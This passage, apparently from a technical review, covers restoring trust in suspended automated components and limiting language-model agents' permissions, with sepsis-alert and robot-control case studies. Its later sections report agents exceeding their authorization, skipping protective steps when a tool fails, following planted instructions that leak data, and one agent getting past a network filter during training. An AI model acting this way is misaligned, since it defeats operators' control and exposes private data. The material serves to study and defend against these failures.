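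*Replay* runs the component on recorded cases with known answers. It is fast, and engineers can include rare events and the incident that led to the revocation. But the recordings also contain the effects of whoever was acting at the time. Michigan Engineering's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes this problem in the sepsis model that the University of Michigan had paused. In an evaluation on 77,000 adult patients, the model looked accurate on predictions it made after patients had received tests or treatment for sepsis, but by then their doctors already suspected it. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports that the original model used antibiotics as a predictor. Engineers can reduce the problem by cutting off each record at the point where the component would have had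 to act.

In a *staged return*, the component gets a small share of the real work, and the operator compares its results with the fallback's. Only this method shows the effects of the component's own actions. The system has to choose the share at random, since success on easy cases doesn't show that the component can handle hard ones. A small share also can't reveal effects that appear only at full scale. For example, redirecting all the reads that the component would reject might overload another drive, even though redirecting 2% of disk reads won't.

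Staged return is often slow too. If a component normally makes ten decisions a minute and gets back 2% of them, it makes one every five minutes and takes about 25 hours to make 300. Any failures during that time affect real users, so it makes sense to test the component with replay first, then with shadow running, and to return real work only if it passes both.

### Three reasons to restore

The operator also needs a reason to think the component can work again. That reason affects which checks are needed and what happens to the change detector's reference data.

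| Reason | What the operator has to check | Reference data |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions have returned to normal | Both inputs and results match those from before the alarm | Keep the old set |
| Engineers have retrained the component | The new version does well on cases it did not train on, from old and new conditions | Build a new set for the new version |
| The new conditions are harmless | The unchanged component gets good results in them | Add a set from the tested period and keep the old one |

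The absence of an alarm is weak evidence that conditions have returned to normal, because engineers set detectors to raise an alarm only when the evidence of change is strong. A detector that monitors only inputs also can't show whether the relation between inputs and correct answers has recovered. The operator therefore needs the correct answers for some recent cases.

Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues (2026), in *Drift-to-Action Controllers*, build a controller that requests correct answers for a few recent cases and uses them to calculate an upper bound on the current risk. The bound remains valid however often the controller checks it. If the bound is below a set limit, the system runs normally with small corrections. If not, it hands cases over, then retrains the model or returns to an earlier version, with waiting periods between these steps. The bound is high when there are few answers,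 so a lack of evidence keeps the component restricted, which is sensible. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* reports almost no safety violations and fast recovery in tests with delayed answers.

**If engineers have retrained the component,** they have to test the exact version they want to deploy. The previous version's record is little evidence of how the new one will perform, and testing the training method isn't enough because its results can vary widely. In *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner*, the study of learned robot skills mentioned earlier, the best success rate of a single training method ranged from 23% to 73% depending on the random starting point. Engineers also have to test an older version before returning to it, because it may no longer suit its surroundings.

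**The new conditions are harmless.** The operator then changes only the detector, which would otherwise keep raising the alarm. This is the easiest case to get wrong, because replacing the reference data silences the alarm whether or not the component works. The component therefore has to be tested before the data is replaced. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026), which concerns systems that answer questions from retrieved documents, makes this order a formal rule. The managing software may change the model, the documents or a threshold based on everything it has observed so far, but it may not use a new configuration until the certificate covering it exists.

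### Why 299 trials

The earlier figure of about 300 clean test runs, for claiming with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%, comes from a short calculation. If a component's true failure rate were exactly 1%, the chance of n independent trials without a failure would be 0.99ⁿ. This is 5.004% after 298 trials and 4.954% after 299, so 299 is the smallest number that brings the chance below 5%. For a failure rate of p, the number is

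n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

which gives 59 trials for a limit of 5% and 2,995 for a limit of 0.1%.

The 95% is the share of bad components that the test rejects, not the probability that a component that passes is good. That probability also depends on how likely the component was to be bad before the test, and a component under suspicion is more likely than most to be bad. Suppose nine out of ten suspended components fail 1% of the time and the tenth fails 0.1% of the time. The test admits 5% of the bad ones and 74% of the good ones, so about 38% of the components that pass are bad.

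A test that allows no failures therefore also rejects a quarter of the components that fail only once in a thousand trials. A longer test that allows one or two failures rejects far fewer of them.

| Failures allowed | Trials needed | Chance of passing at a 1% failure rate | Chance of passing at a 0.1% failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 5% | 74% |
| 1 | 473 | 5% | 92% |
| 2 | 628 | 5% | 97% |

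The operator has to choose a row before the test begins. With one failure in 299 trials, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 1.6%, so the test does not support a claim of less than 1%. If the operator then adds 174 trials and uses the second row instead, a component with a 1% failure rate has two ways to pass, and its chance of passing rises from 5% to 7.6%.

### Related trials

The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent. If the 299 trials come in about 30 batches of ten, and all the trials in a batch succeed or fail together, the operator has only about 30 independent trials and can claim only that the failure rate is below 9.5%.

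Medical models produce many such batches. Wong and colleagues describe sepsis models that calculate a score for each patient every 15 minutes. The typical patient at Michigan had 93 scores, so 299 scores could come from only four patients.

What counts as a trial can change the result greatly. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, evaluated the second version of the same commercial model on 31,951 hospital stays. They measured the AUC, the chance that a model scores a case with sepsis higher than one without, so guessing gives 0.5. The AUC was 0.86 when they took each patient's highest score before sepsis began, and 0.62 when they counted every score. Both figures are correct, but a nurse who has to react to each alert will experience something closer to the lower one.

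A good average can also hide failures in the cases that matter most, as Lanotte showed for urgent alerts. The operator needs a separate test for those cases, which may take far longer. In the earlier example of a hospital system with 1,000 alerts a day, 299 alerts of any kind arrive in about seven hours, but 299 urgent ones take 15 days. Lanotte adds that even a valid test covers only the period in which it took place. Extending the result to the next month requires assuming that conditions will stay the same.

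### Repeated attempts

A component that fails the test will often get another try, perhaps after some retraining. If the retraining doesn't help and the failure rate stays at 1%, each attempt still has a 5% chance of passing, and the chance of passing at least once in ten attempts is about 40%. A circuit breaker repeats its half-open trials automatically after every wait, so a bad component behind one will probably pass eventually.

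One remedy is to spread the 5% over all the attempts in the component's life. The first attempt might use 2.5% and the next 1.25%, halving each time so that the total never exceeds 5%. The first three attempts then need 368, 437 and 505 trials without a failure, about 69 more each time. Lanotte and *Certified Adaptive Refresh* budget for repeated attempts in advance.

The trials must also be new. If engineers adjust a model until it handles the same 299 recorded cases, its success on them is weak evidence that it will handle new ones. Lanotte therefore counts only results that arrive after the candidate is chosen. This mistake is especially easy to make with replay, because the recordings are always at hand and the ones most useful for testing are also the most useful for training.

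### The price of a strict gate

*Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner* tested a strict admission gate for learned skills on simulated robot arms. The gate rejected all twelve versions that the researchers had deliberately made worse, but it also rejected 22.5% of the sound versions.

The gate caught all twelve bad versions, but the way the researchers calibrated it nearly guaranteed that result. Even with independent tests, twelve catches out of twelve would support only the claim that the gate catches at least 78% of bad versions. The case for a strict gate is stronger than this result alone would make it, because the monitor behind the gate, which looked for a dip in performance after deployment, caught only nine of the twelve. All three misses came from the same random starting point, so the tests were probably not independent.

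If the wrongful rejections were purely random, a sound version would need 1.3 attempts on average, and one in twenty would fail twice. The extra attempts matter little if a test takes an hour and the fallback does the job nearly as well, but much more if each test takes a month or the robot stands idle in the meantime.

In the same study, the safety shield removed 98% to 100% of rule violations on five of the six tasks, but it did so by discarding the robot's actions, and the robot never completed a task. A gate therefore has to measure completed tasks as well as violations.

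### Switching back in the Neural Simplex Architecture

How strict a gate has to be depends on what happens after it admits a bad component. In a Simplex system, the decision module continues to check every command, so returning control too early causes another interruption rather than an accident. But in the original Simplex, once the baseline controller had taken over, it stayed in control until somebody re-enabled the advanced controller by hand.

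Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, added an automatic return, which they called *reverse switching*, and used the waiting time to retrain the controller. While the baseline is in control:

1. The neural controller runs in shadow and proposes a command at every step.
2. Software simulates what that command would have done.
3. If the command would have taken the machine out of the recoverable region, the controller receives a large penalty. Otherwise its reward depends on how well the command serves the task.
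4. The software updates the controller and checks whether it can have control back.

Phan and colleagues tried two rules for returning control to the neural controller. One simulates the neural controller for several steps and returns control if the machine would stay within the region throughout. The other, a form of hysteresis, returns control once the machine is well away from the region's boundary. They simulated a small rover among obstacles. When the rover is at full speed, the baseline takes over if the next command would bring it within 0.41 m of an obstacle. The neural controller gets control back only when the nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 m away, which rules out another takeover for at least 0.4 seconds.

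The baseline had to take over in 456 of 10,000 runs, which gave the software about 71,000 chances to retrain the neural controller. Phan and colleagues then tested the controller alone from 1,000 starting positions.

| Result of the run | Before retraining | After 20,000 updates | After 50,000 | After 71,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controller proposed an unsafe command | 100 | 79 | 43 | 8 |
| Time ran out | 35 | 49 | 50 | 22 |
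| Rover reached its target | 865 | 872 | 907 | 970 |

The final version is clearly better, but halfway through the process the rover ran out of time more often than at the start. An operator who watched only the unsafe commands would have missed this new problem. Eight unsafe runs in 1,000 don't support a claim that the unsafe rate is below 1%, because the upper limit at 95% confidence is about 1.4%. The obstacles were also in the same places in training and testing.

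The second simulation was of an artificial pancreas, a device that gives insulin to people with diabetes. Its baseline controller turns the insulin pump off, because nothing can take back an excessive dose. Phan and colleagues deliberately started with a poorly trained controller, which reached an unrecoverable state in all 1,000 test runs. After retraining, it never did in 1,000 runs. This result supports a claim that the retrained controller reaches such a state in less than 0.3% of runs, but only for simulated patients like those in the test.

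Phan and colleagues also tested how a controller should learn from commands that a safeguard blocks. They trained some controllers to balance a pendulum using data in which the fallback controller's safe command replaced each unsafe one. These controllers proposed unsafe commands in all 1,000 test runs, while those penalized for their own unsafe commands did so in none. A restricted component that learns only from the fallback's decisions may therefore never learn to avoid the mistakes that led to its restriction.

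Retraining the controller and checking it before its return both rely on an accurate simulation of the machine. If trust fell because the machine itself has changed, for example through a worn brake, the simulation may be wrong in the same way as the controller. The controller would then learn the wrong behaviour in retraining and still pass the check. Phan and colleagues left this problem to future work.

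### Giving a controller time to recover

Some recent controllers can adapt to a fault without retraining. They identify what has changed from how the machine responds to their commands, so they have to stay in control for a while to recover. A safeguard that takes over at the first sign of trouble can prevent this recovery, even when the controller might have managed without it.

*Reliability-Asymmetric Spacecraft Autonomy* (Shojaei, 2026) reports that, in a simulated spacecraft, a safety shield that switched to a holding mode and stayed there could suppress even a capable controller. The learned controller recovered from 97.8% of faults in which an actuator, a device that turns the craft, worked in reverse, and from 94.4% of faults in which an actuator responded too strongly or too weakly. The best established adaptive method recovered from 55% of the second kind, and a standard controller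 that took no account of faults recovered from none.

Shojaei's solution is a *recovery deadline*, which sets how long the controller may take before the shield steps in. It uses split-conformal prediction, a statistical method that needs no assumption about the shape of the data. In its standard form, the method would set a deadline like this:

1. Engineers cause n faults in tests and record how long the controller takes to recover from each.
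2. They choose how often the deadline may cut off a controller that would have recovered, for example α = 5%.
3. They sort the times from shortest to longest and use the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

With 99 recorded recoveries and α = 5%, the deadline is the 95th-shortest recovery time. If that time is 40 seconds, the shield waits up to 40 seconds. As long as new faults resemble those in the tests, at most 5% of recoveries will take longer. The method needs at least 19 recorded recoveries for α = 5% and at least 99 for α = 1%.

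With the deadline, Shojaei reports, the controller stayed 94.5% autonomous while the shield still caught cases where it failed to recover. This is encouraging, but the guarantee has several limits:

- **New faults must resemble the recorded ones.** On faults outside the range used in training, even a retrained version of Shojaei's controller recovered only 57% to 67% of the time.
- **Some faults have no recovery time.** If the controller recovers from only 94.4% of faults, no deadline is long enough for 95% of all faults. The 5% can then apply only to faults from which the controller would eventually recover.
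- **The machine may not have that long.** The deadline describes how quickly the controller usually recovers, and the recoverable region determines how long the machine can safely wait. The shield has to act on whichever limit comes first.

A controller that meets its deadline may still be too weak for the work ahead. *Diagnose, Recover, Certify* (2026) adds a check for this. A machine whose motors have changed gets a fixed budget for working out how. The software then adjusts its commands to allow for any remaining uncertainty. For example, if a motor is equally likely to deliver full or half force, the software multiplies its commands by 1.2, a compromise between 1 (right for full force) and 2 (right for half).

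The software next predicts how well the machine will do each task and calculates a cautious lower limit:

L = μ − σ√((1 − α)/α)

Here μ is the predicted score, σ is its standard deviation and α is the permitted risk. For a risk of 5%, the limit L is about 4.4 standard deviations below the predicted score, so a prediction of 80 with a standard deviation of 5 gives a limit of 58. The machine uses the recovered controller if L is at least the minimum score for the task, and the fallback otherwise.

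Because each task has its own limit, a machine can regain its permissions for easy tasks before difficult ones. The guarantee again depends on the model behind the predictions. If that model is wrong about the machine's fault, it may also overestimate the machine's recovery.

### The sepsis alerts at the University of Michigan

The hospital system that paused its sepsis alerts in April 2020 had no such procedure to follow. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), one of whom chaired the hospital's committee for clinical AI, confirm the decision in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, a letter to the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They write that the pandemic changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis, and that the alerts were spurious. The study of 24 hospitals described in the first section was more cautious.

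The right check before the model returns to use depends on which explanation is correct. If COVID-19 had changed what a fever meant, the hospital needed confirmed diagnoses to show that the model worked again. If the patients were sicker on average, the alerts would have become less frequent once routine patients came back. The alerts had not become less frequent by the end of the study. Wong and colleagues report that five weeks after the first COVID-19 case, the model was flagging 23% of patients a day across the four hospital systems, compared with about 9% before.

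The alerts later resumed, since Wong and colleagues state in their 2026 paper that Michigan used the original model for live alerts until it adopted the second version. Michigan's data for the second version begin on 11 November 2024. The alerts may have resumed much earlier, because the chair of the hospital's AI committee speaks of the alert threshold in the present tense in Michigan Medicine's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*. The medical literature apparently doesn't record when the alerts resumed or what was checked beforehand.

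In June 2021, Michigan researchers published a general test of the original model, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021), which covered 38,455 hospital stays. Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* gives the AUC as 0.63, compared with the developer's reported 0.76 to 0.83. A patient who set off an alert had a 12% chance of having sepsis, so doctors had to examine eight patients to find one case. After a result like that, the hospital has to check whether the model was good enough before the pandemic, as well as whether conditions have returned to normal, before it restores the alerts.

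The change to the second version is much better documented. Michigan and three other hospital systems each adjusted the new model to their own past patients before using it. They then kept the old model running silently so Wong and colleagues could compare the two on the same patients. The new model did better at every site. Its AUC was lowest at Michigan, at 0.82. When the threshold there was set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% of the patients the model flagged had sepsis. The threshold needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from 14 at Michigan to 37 at another site, so a threshold that works at one hospital may be useless at another.

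The comparison may slightly favour the new model because only its alerts reached the staff. The study counted a case as sepsis only if a doctor had ordered a body-fluid culture and antibiotics. An alert could prompt a doctor to order them, which would help a doubtful case meet the definition.

Finlayson and colleagues suggest running a model silently before using it in a new clinical setting, and a hospital in a pandemic is arguably a new setting. In the 2026 study, about 11 patients a day at Michigan met the definition of sepsis. At that rate, it would take a little over a month to collect the roughly 370 cases needed to measure the share that a model catches to within 5 percentage points. During that month, nurses and doctors would have to find every case without the model's alerts.

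## Changing what a language-model agent may do

The hospital in Michigan had one model producing one kind of alert, so suspending it took a single decision. A language-model agent usually has several kinds of authority. An agent that answers a company's email may also be able to read the customer database, run code and give work to other agents. To withdraw trust from it, an operator has to decide which of these powers to remove, and removing the wrong ones can stop useful work or even make the agent less safe.

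### Where an agent's authority lies

A language model only produces text. The software around it turns some of that text into actions, so the agent can take only the actions that this software and the services it calls allow.

| Source of authority | Example | How to cut it |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | A function that sends email | Refuse calls to the function |
| Credentials | A database password | Cancel the password at the database |
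| Data | Customer records | Provide a view with fewer rows or columns |
| Sub-agents | A second agent that does research | Revoke the permissions it received from the first |
| Network access | Requests to any website | Allow only listed addresses |

These sources overlap, so an agent that loses its email function may still be able to send the same message through a general web-request tool. Engineers therefore have to identify the effect they want to prevent, such as data leaving the company, and close every route to it. Hiding a tool from the model is not enough if the software still carries out calls to that tool.

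### Why permissions fixed at the start fit badly

An agent with fixed permissions keeps them even after a misleading web page has made it unreliable. Shi and colleagues call this a mismatch between trust and authorization. For example, permission to read email lets an agent summarise meeting notes, but a misled agent can use the same permission to search for password-reset links.

They also argue that no test before deployment can determine, for every agent, whether it will ever take a forbidden action. Suppose such a test existed. Someone could then build an agent that runs an arbitrary program and deletes a protected file if, and only if, that program finishes. Testing the agent would show whether the program ever finishes, but mathematicians have proved that no general method can determine this.

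The proof rules out predicting the behaviour of every possible agent, but fixed limits do not require such predictions. A gate that refuses all deletions will stop this agent from deleting anything. The practical problem with fixed permissions is that a limit tight enough for when an agent is least reliable would prevent much of its useful work.

Shi and colleagues instead use the ratio of trust to risk described in the first section. They calculate trust by multiplying several scores between 0 and 1, including scores for the reliability of the information's source, the model's certainty and the tool's safety. Risk is the highest of three scores, for how confidential the data are, how hard the action is to reverse and how widely its effects could spread. One very low trust score therefore makes the whole ratio low, and low scores for other risks can't offset a high one.

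Shi and colleagues give an example from December 2025, when an agent built into a phone reportedly caused WeChat and Alipay to freeze users' accounts. Users had asked it to buy tickets in flash sales, and it tapped the screen faster than any person could, so the services treated it as a bot. The agent had permission to tap, and the request was genuine. Shi and colleagues calculate a ratio of 1.0 × 0.9 × 0.2 / 0.9 = 0.2, where the 0.2 in the numerator reflects the inhuman speed. Their system requires a ratio of 1.2, so it would have blocked the taps.

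But this example doesn't test the trust estimate. Trust can't exceed 1, so with a risk of 0.9 the ratio can't exceed 1.11, and even a perfectly trusted agent would fall short of the required 1.2. The other example has the same problem, with a risk of 1.0 and a required ratio of 1.5. Always asking a person before a payment may be a good policy, but it doesn't require a trust estimate. TRAP's top level is also unreachable, so engineers should check that an agent can reach every threshold they set.

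### Agents that go further than the task allows

An agent can exceed its authority without being attacked. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that has to draft a follow-up email. It already has the contact record it needs, but it also searches private sales records and a manager's mailbox to improve the draft. The paper calls this *authorization drift*. An agent can drift by using data or tools it has no permission for, by doing more than the user asked, or by carrying on after the task should have ended.

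The benchmark contains 648 tasks. Each has a permitted route that takes some effort and a tempting shortcut that isn't permitted. An ordinary-looking detail in a tool's reply reveals the shortcut, but the reply doesn't tell the agent to take it. Each step may look reasonable to the agent, but a single unauthorised call counts as drift. A gate that checked each call against the agent's permissions could therefore block that call without judging the whole sequence.

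Cao and colleagues tested 13 models. The table shows five of them.

| Model | Completed the task | Drifted | Completed without drifting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 92.5% | 60.5% | 37.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.3% | 57.1% | 39.9% |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 91.9% | 43.4% | 52.7% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 82.5% | 23.6% | 62.7% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 26.9% | 2.9% | 25.1% |

Models that completed more tasks generally drifted more. Basing trust on completed tasks would rank Qwen3.6-35B-A3B first, although Ministral-3-14B completed far more tasks within its permissions. Llama-4-Maverick rarely drifted, but mainly because it rarely got far enough to do so. An operator has to measure completion and boundary violations separately, and also count the runs that complete the task without a violation.

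The shortcuts were mostly avoidable. In 86% of the tasks that Cao and colleagues analysed, at least one run succeeded without drifting. But each of the two models that drifted most did so in more than 80% of its attempts at the tasks where it drifted at all, so rerunning an agent is a poor remedy.

Agents tended to collect too much data between about 20% and 50% of the way through a run, to widen the task or continue too long between 60% and 80%, and to use unauthorised tools later still. A system could therefore limit how many records an agent may read early in a run and check near the end whether the task is already complete. Cao and colleagues recommend both kinds of control but did not test them.

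Making the agent plan first and then carry it out is not a reliable solution to drift. In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, it reduced drift from 61% to 8%, but the share of runs that succeeded without drifting also fell, from 37% to about 21%. In Llama-3.1-8B, drift rose from 12% to 21%.

These rates don't measure how often agents drift in ordinary use. Cao and colleagues kept only tasks in which agents took a designed shortcut in at least two of eight trial runs, or which passed after revision or human review. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B produced half of those trial runs, so this selection may have raised that model's drift rate. A person who checked 20 of the finished tasks judged the permitted route workable in only 70%. However, the benchmark counts only violations its designers listed in advance, so it would miss any other unauthorised route an agent found.

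### Fitting permissions to the task

The sales records in the email example were useful to the agent only because it had access to them. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, tests a system that withholds such access from the start. It grants a permission only if three checks allow it:

1. The agent's department may use that permission at all.
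2. A classifier that reads the task description predicts that the task needs it.
3. It doesn't complete a forbidden combination, such as reading a database and making web requests in a department that has no reason to do both.

The third check addresses what the software developer Simon Willison calls the lethal trifecta. An agent that can read private data, read untrusted content and communicate with the outside world may follow an instruction hidden in the untrusted content and send the private data out. Removing any one of these three abilities prevents this kind of leak, so a system can remove the one the task needs least.

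Noyan wrote the tests around an invented company with six departments and 15 permissions. Each permission carries one to three risk points, for a total of 31. The classifier is RoBERTa-large, a language model with 355 million parameters, fine-tuned on 500 labelled task descriptions. Noyan tested it on another 100.

Department limits alone removed 27.9% of the risk points, and adding the classifier raised this to 84.4%, leaving an average of about 5 points per task. Only about 11% of the remaining risk was unnecessary. But 23% of the tasks lost at least one permission they needed. The 84.4% includes the risk points removed by those mistakes, so a system that refused every permission would score 100%.

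A looser setting reduces these mistakes but grants more unnecessary permissions. Noyan compared the fine-tuned classifier with Claude Haiku 4.5, a much larger general model that received six examples. The table shows the classifiers' results without the department limits.

| Classifier and setting | Unnecessary risk points per task | Tasks that lost a needed permission |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large, strictest | 0.42 | 27% |
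| RoBERTa-large, recommended | 0.53 | 21% |
| RoBERTa-large, loosest | 0.97 | 16% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, strictest | 0.67 | 22% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, recommended | 0.91 | 14% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, loosest | 2.88 | 10% |

Before the experiments, Noyan required for real use that fewer than 10% of tasks lose a needed permission and that precision, the share of granted permissions that were needed, be at least 90%. No setting met both requirements. At a company that gives its agents 1,000 tasks a day, an error rate of 23% would produce about 230 failures or requests for extra permission a day. People who handle that many requests may soon approve them without reading them, as Metere warned.

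If someone bypasses the classifier, the system falls back to giving the agent every permission its department may use, minus the forbidden combinations. In three departments this reduced the risk points by 11.5% to 13.6%, but it blocked 6% to 31% of legitimate tasks. Of the 57 blocked tasks, 56 didn't need both permissions in the forbidden pair and lost one only because the department was entitled to both. Noyan suggests blocking one permission only after the agent has used the other, which should avoid nearly all of these mistakes, but hasn't tested this.

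Task-based scoping also doesn't respond to what happens during the task, because the classifier sets permissions before the agent starts. Scoping limits the damage an unreliable agent can do but can't detect that the agent has become unreliable. A system could use it to set the starting permissions, then reduce them further if the agent's trust level falls.

### When an agent loses a tool

When a tool stops working, agents often look for another way to do the task, which is normally an advantage. But if the tool protected something, the new way may leave out that protection. *The Detour Is the Danger* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that must scan a report for sensitive information before uploading it. When the scanner is unavailable, the agent may upload the report without a scan.

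They tested seven models on tasks involving files, uploads and database queries. When a protective tool stopped working, the agent acted without the protection in 41 of 249 runs. When a randomly chosen tool failed instead, this happened in 9 of 247 runs. The agent still completed the task in 39 of these 50 runs, so an operator who checked only the result would have seen nothing wrong. Agents also skipped the protection in a third of the runs without any fault, so poor recovery from faults is only part of the problem.

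Telling the agent about the failure didn't reliably help. In 68 runs of a follow-up experiment, agents kept planning unprotected actions after receiving genuine evidence that the protection was missing.

Ma and colleagues' defence, called ARGUS, attaches each requirement to the action it protects and not to a particular tool. The agent may use any scanner, but it can't upload a file without a valid scan. ARGUS enforces this in several ways:

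- **Evidence belongs to one version.** If the agent edits the file after the scan, the old scan no longer counts.
- **Alternative plans run on a copy first.** A plan that changes a file before backing it up fails, because the backup would no longer contain the original.
- **Every sensitive action faces a new check.** A plan that passed earlier can't go ahead if the file or the agent's permissions have since changed.

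In a separate test of 864 runs, agents acted without a required protection 97 times in the 288 runs without ARGUS and never in the 576 runs with it. A working gate should produce this result, since it refuses any action that lacks the evidence.

With a gate that only refused actions, GPT-4o mini safely completed 9 of 35 tasks in which a tool had failed. It safely completed 21 of 33 when the gate also explained what was missing and how to obtain it. DeepSeek Flash improved from 28 of 36 to 35 of 35. Other models gained less. A refusal should therefore name the missing condition and any permitted way to meet it.

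These experiments made tools fail and did not withdraw permissions, but the agent's situation is similar because a call that used to work no longer does. Cutting an agent's network access might also cut off its scanner, so the system should first block the actions that depend on the scanner. If task-based scoping wrongly removes a permission, the agent may likewise look for a way around the gap.

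Permissions can also change after a gate has approved a plan. Ma and colleagues ran scripted tests in which an agent's authority changed or became impossible to verify between the approval and the action. One version of ARGUS relied on the original authority and let all 112 outdated actions through, while another checked the current authority before each action and rejected them all.

### Finding where the drift began

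Once a system has stopped an agent, somebody has to find out what it did. The alarm may have come several steps after the agent left its task. El Hamraoui, Jose and colleagues (2026), in *A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery*, use a small language model, separate from the agent, to work backwards through the agent's steps:

1. It starts at the step where an outside detector suspects that the drift began.
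2. It decides whether this step served the original task.
3. If not, it lists any changes that the step made to outside systems, such as a sent email, and consults the documentation to judge whether they are reversible.
4. It moves back one step and repeats the process until it has found several good steps in a row.
5. It then either returns the agent to a point before the drift or calls in a person.

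Suppose the detector flags step 20 as suspect, and the model classifies steps 17 to 20 as off-task and steps 14 to 16 as fine. If the agent only read data in steps 17 to 20, it can resume after step 16. If it sent an email at step 18, a person has to decide what to do, because deleting the step from the agent's history doesn't recall the email.

The published procedure searches only backwards from the suspected step. If the detector flags step 20 but the agent stopped at step 25, the search misses anything the agent changed after step 20. Starting from the last step would be safer.

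Returning the agent to an earlier step also doesn't remove whatever caused the drift. If a misleading document is still in the mailbox, the agent will probably read it again. The recovery model therefore gives the agent a warning about the document.

El Hamraoui and colleagues tested this on 40 tasks in simulated apps, where a planted instruction diverted the agent. The table shows the average score for completing the original task.

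| Agent and cause of drift | No drift | Drift, no recovery | Small recovery model | Agent's own model used for recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, cause gone after the return | 35.3% | 0% | 27.5% | 32.5% |
| GPT-4o, cause still present | 42.5% | 0% | 35.0% | 45.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini, cause still present | 20.0% | 0% | 7.5% | 12.5% |

Recovery restored most of the lost performance with GPT-4o but much less with GPT-4o-mini, which often failed to use the warning. There were only 40 tasks, so small differences are weak evidence, and the score of 45.0% doesn't show that recovery improved on a run without drift. The tests also didn't cover cases in which the agent had changed something outside its own history.

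### Undoing what the agent changed

Those changes are the harder problem. El Hamraoui and colleagues' system identifies reversible changes but doesn't reverse them, so it hands a person every drift that involved a change. They leave automatic reversal to future work.

Before reversing an agent's change, the system should check that the record still contains the value the agent wrote. Suppose an agent wrongly raises a price from 10 to 12, and an employee later sets it to 15. Restoring the price to 10 would erase the employee's correction. The system should also undo the latest change first, because later changes may depend on earlier ones. For example, if the agent created a folder and then moved files into it, the system has to move the files out before deleting the folder.

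The agent that drifted shouldn't do this work with its old permissions. A separate program with access only to the affected records can do it, and the agent can stay restricted until the program finishes.

### Deciding whether to continue

Even after a successful clean-up, the newest saved version of the agent's work may not be a sound place to resume, because it may contain the mistake that caused the trouble. *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents* (Zhang and Liu, 2026) proposes that a system choose a saved version and the next action together, and continue only if the rules permit that combination.

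If an agent is editing a document and version A passed its check, version B failed, and a tool call then timed out, the agent should return to A. But if the call may already have sent a payment, repeating it would be unsafe even from A, so the agent has to wait until someone knows whether the payment went through. It also has to wait if the approval of A has expired.

Zhang and Liu tested the choice of version with 20 pairs of documents written by a language model. A rule that always took the newest version chose the rejected one all 20 times, while a rule that considered the earlier checks chose the approved one. In every case, the model then repaired the document well enough to pass the final check. The result alone would therefore never have revealed the bad choice. (Zhang and Liu built the cases so that the two rules would disagree, so the 20 out of 20 says nothing about how often this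 happens in practice.)

Returning to an approved version also saves work. In one set of scripted eight-step tasks, the agent failed at the last step. Starting again from the beginning took 16 step attempts in total, compared with nine when the agent resumed from the seventh step.

Allowing an agent to continue its task doesn't justify restoring its full authority. A good document shows that the work so far is sound, but not that the agent will behave differently when it meets the same conditions again. The agent can resume with fewer permissions and regain the others by passing the tests in the previous section.

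### How much has run on real agents

Some of these mechanisms have much more evidence behind them than others. The table shows, for each test, whether a language model chose its own actions.

| Part | Did a live agent take part? | What the test left out |
|---|---|---|
| Trust-to-risk ratio, Shi and colleagues | No, only worked examples | Any measured trust score |
| Drift benchmark, Cao and colleagues | Yes, 13 models with simulated tools | Any reduction in permissions |
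| Task-based scoping, Noyan | No, a classifier read task descriptions | How agents behave without the missing permissions |
| ARGUS, Ma and colleagues | Yes, four models in the test of the defence | Live agents in the revocation tests |
| Drift recovery, El Hamraoui and colleagues | Yes, two models with simulated apps | Undoing changes, and a working drift detector |
| Choice of restart point, Zhang and Liu | Partly, a model wrote the documents but not the decisions | Complex tasks and real services |

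The evidence is strongest for gates that check actions, because these gates blocked actions that live agents attempted. It is weakest for changing permissions gradually as trust rises and falls. TRAP tested this only with random numbers. DynaTrust cut off live agents when their scores fell, but it replaced them with new copies and never restored the original agents' permissions. None of these studies follows a live agent as it loses trust, loses some permissions, is checked again and gets those permissions back.

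### What developers did in 2026

Some companies that build the most capable models restrict access to them automatically. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for programming agents, in February 2026. According to its developer documentation, automated monitors would send requests with signs of risky cyber activity to GPT-5.2, an older model with weaker cyber capabilities. Users doing legitimate security work could apply for access by verifying their identity. Restoring access therefore depends on a check of the user, not of the model's reliability.

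Passing a request to a weaker model limits the skill available to carry it out, and a false alarm lowers the quality of the service without cutting it off. However, switching models alone doesn't reduce an agent's authority. A weaker model with the same tools and passwords can still delete the same files.

People made the larger withdrawals of trust in 2026. On 20 July, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused an internal model for long tasks and then brought it back in a limited form. In a post of 31 August, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, from September, describes a two-week pause in some of the company's training and a longer hold on its largest planned training run, which restarted on 28 August.

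OpenAI announced a much broader pause in September. According to the Press Trust of India, an agent in training got past a network filter on 20 September and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run and said it would also pause other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents probed US government websites.

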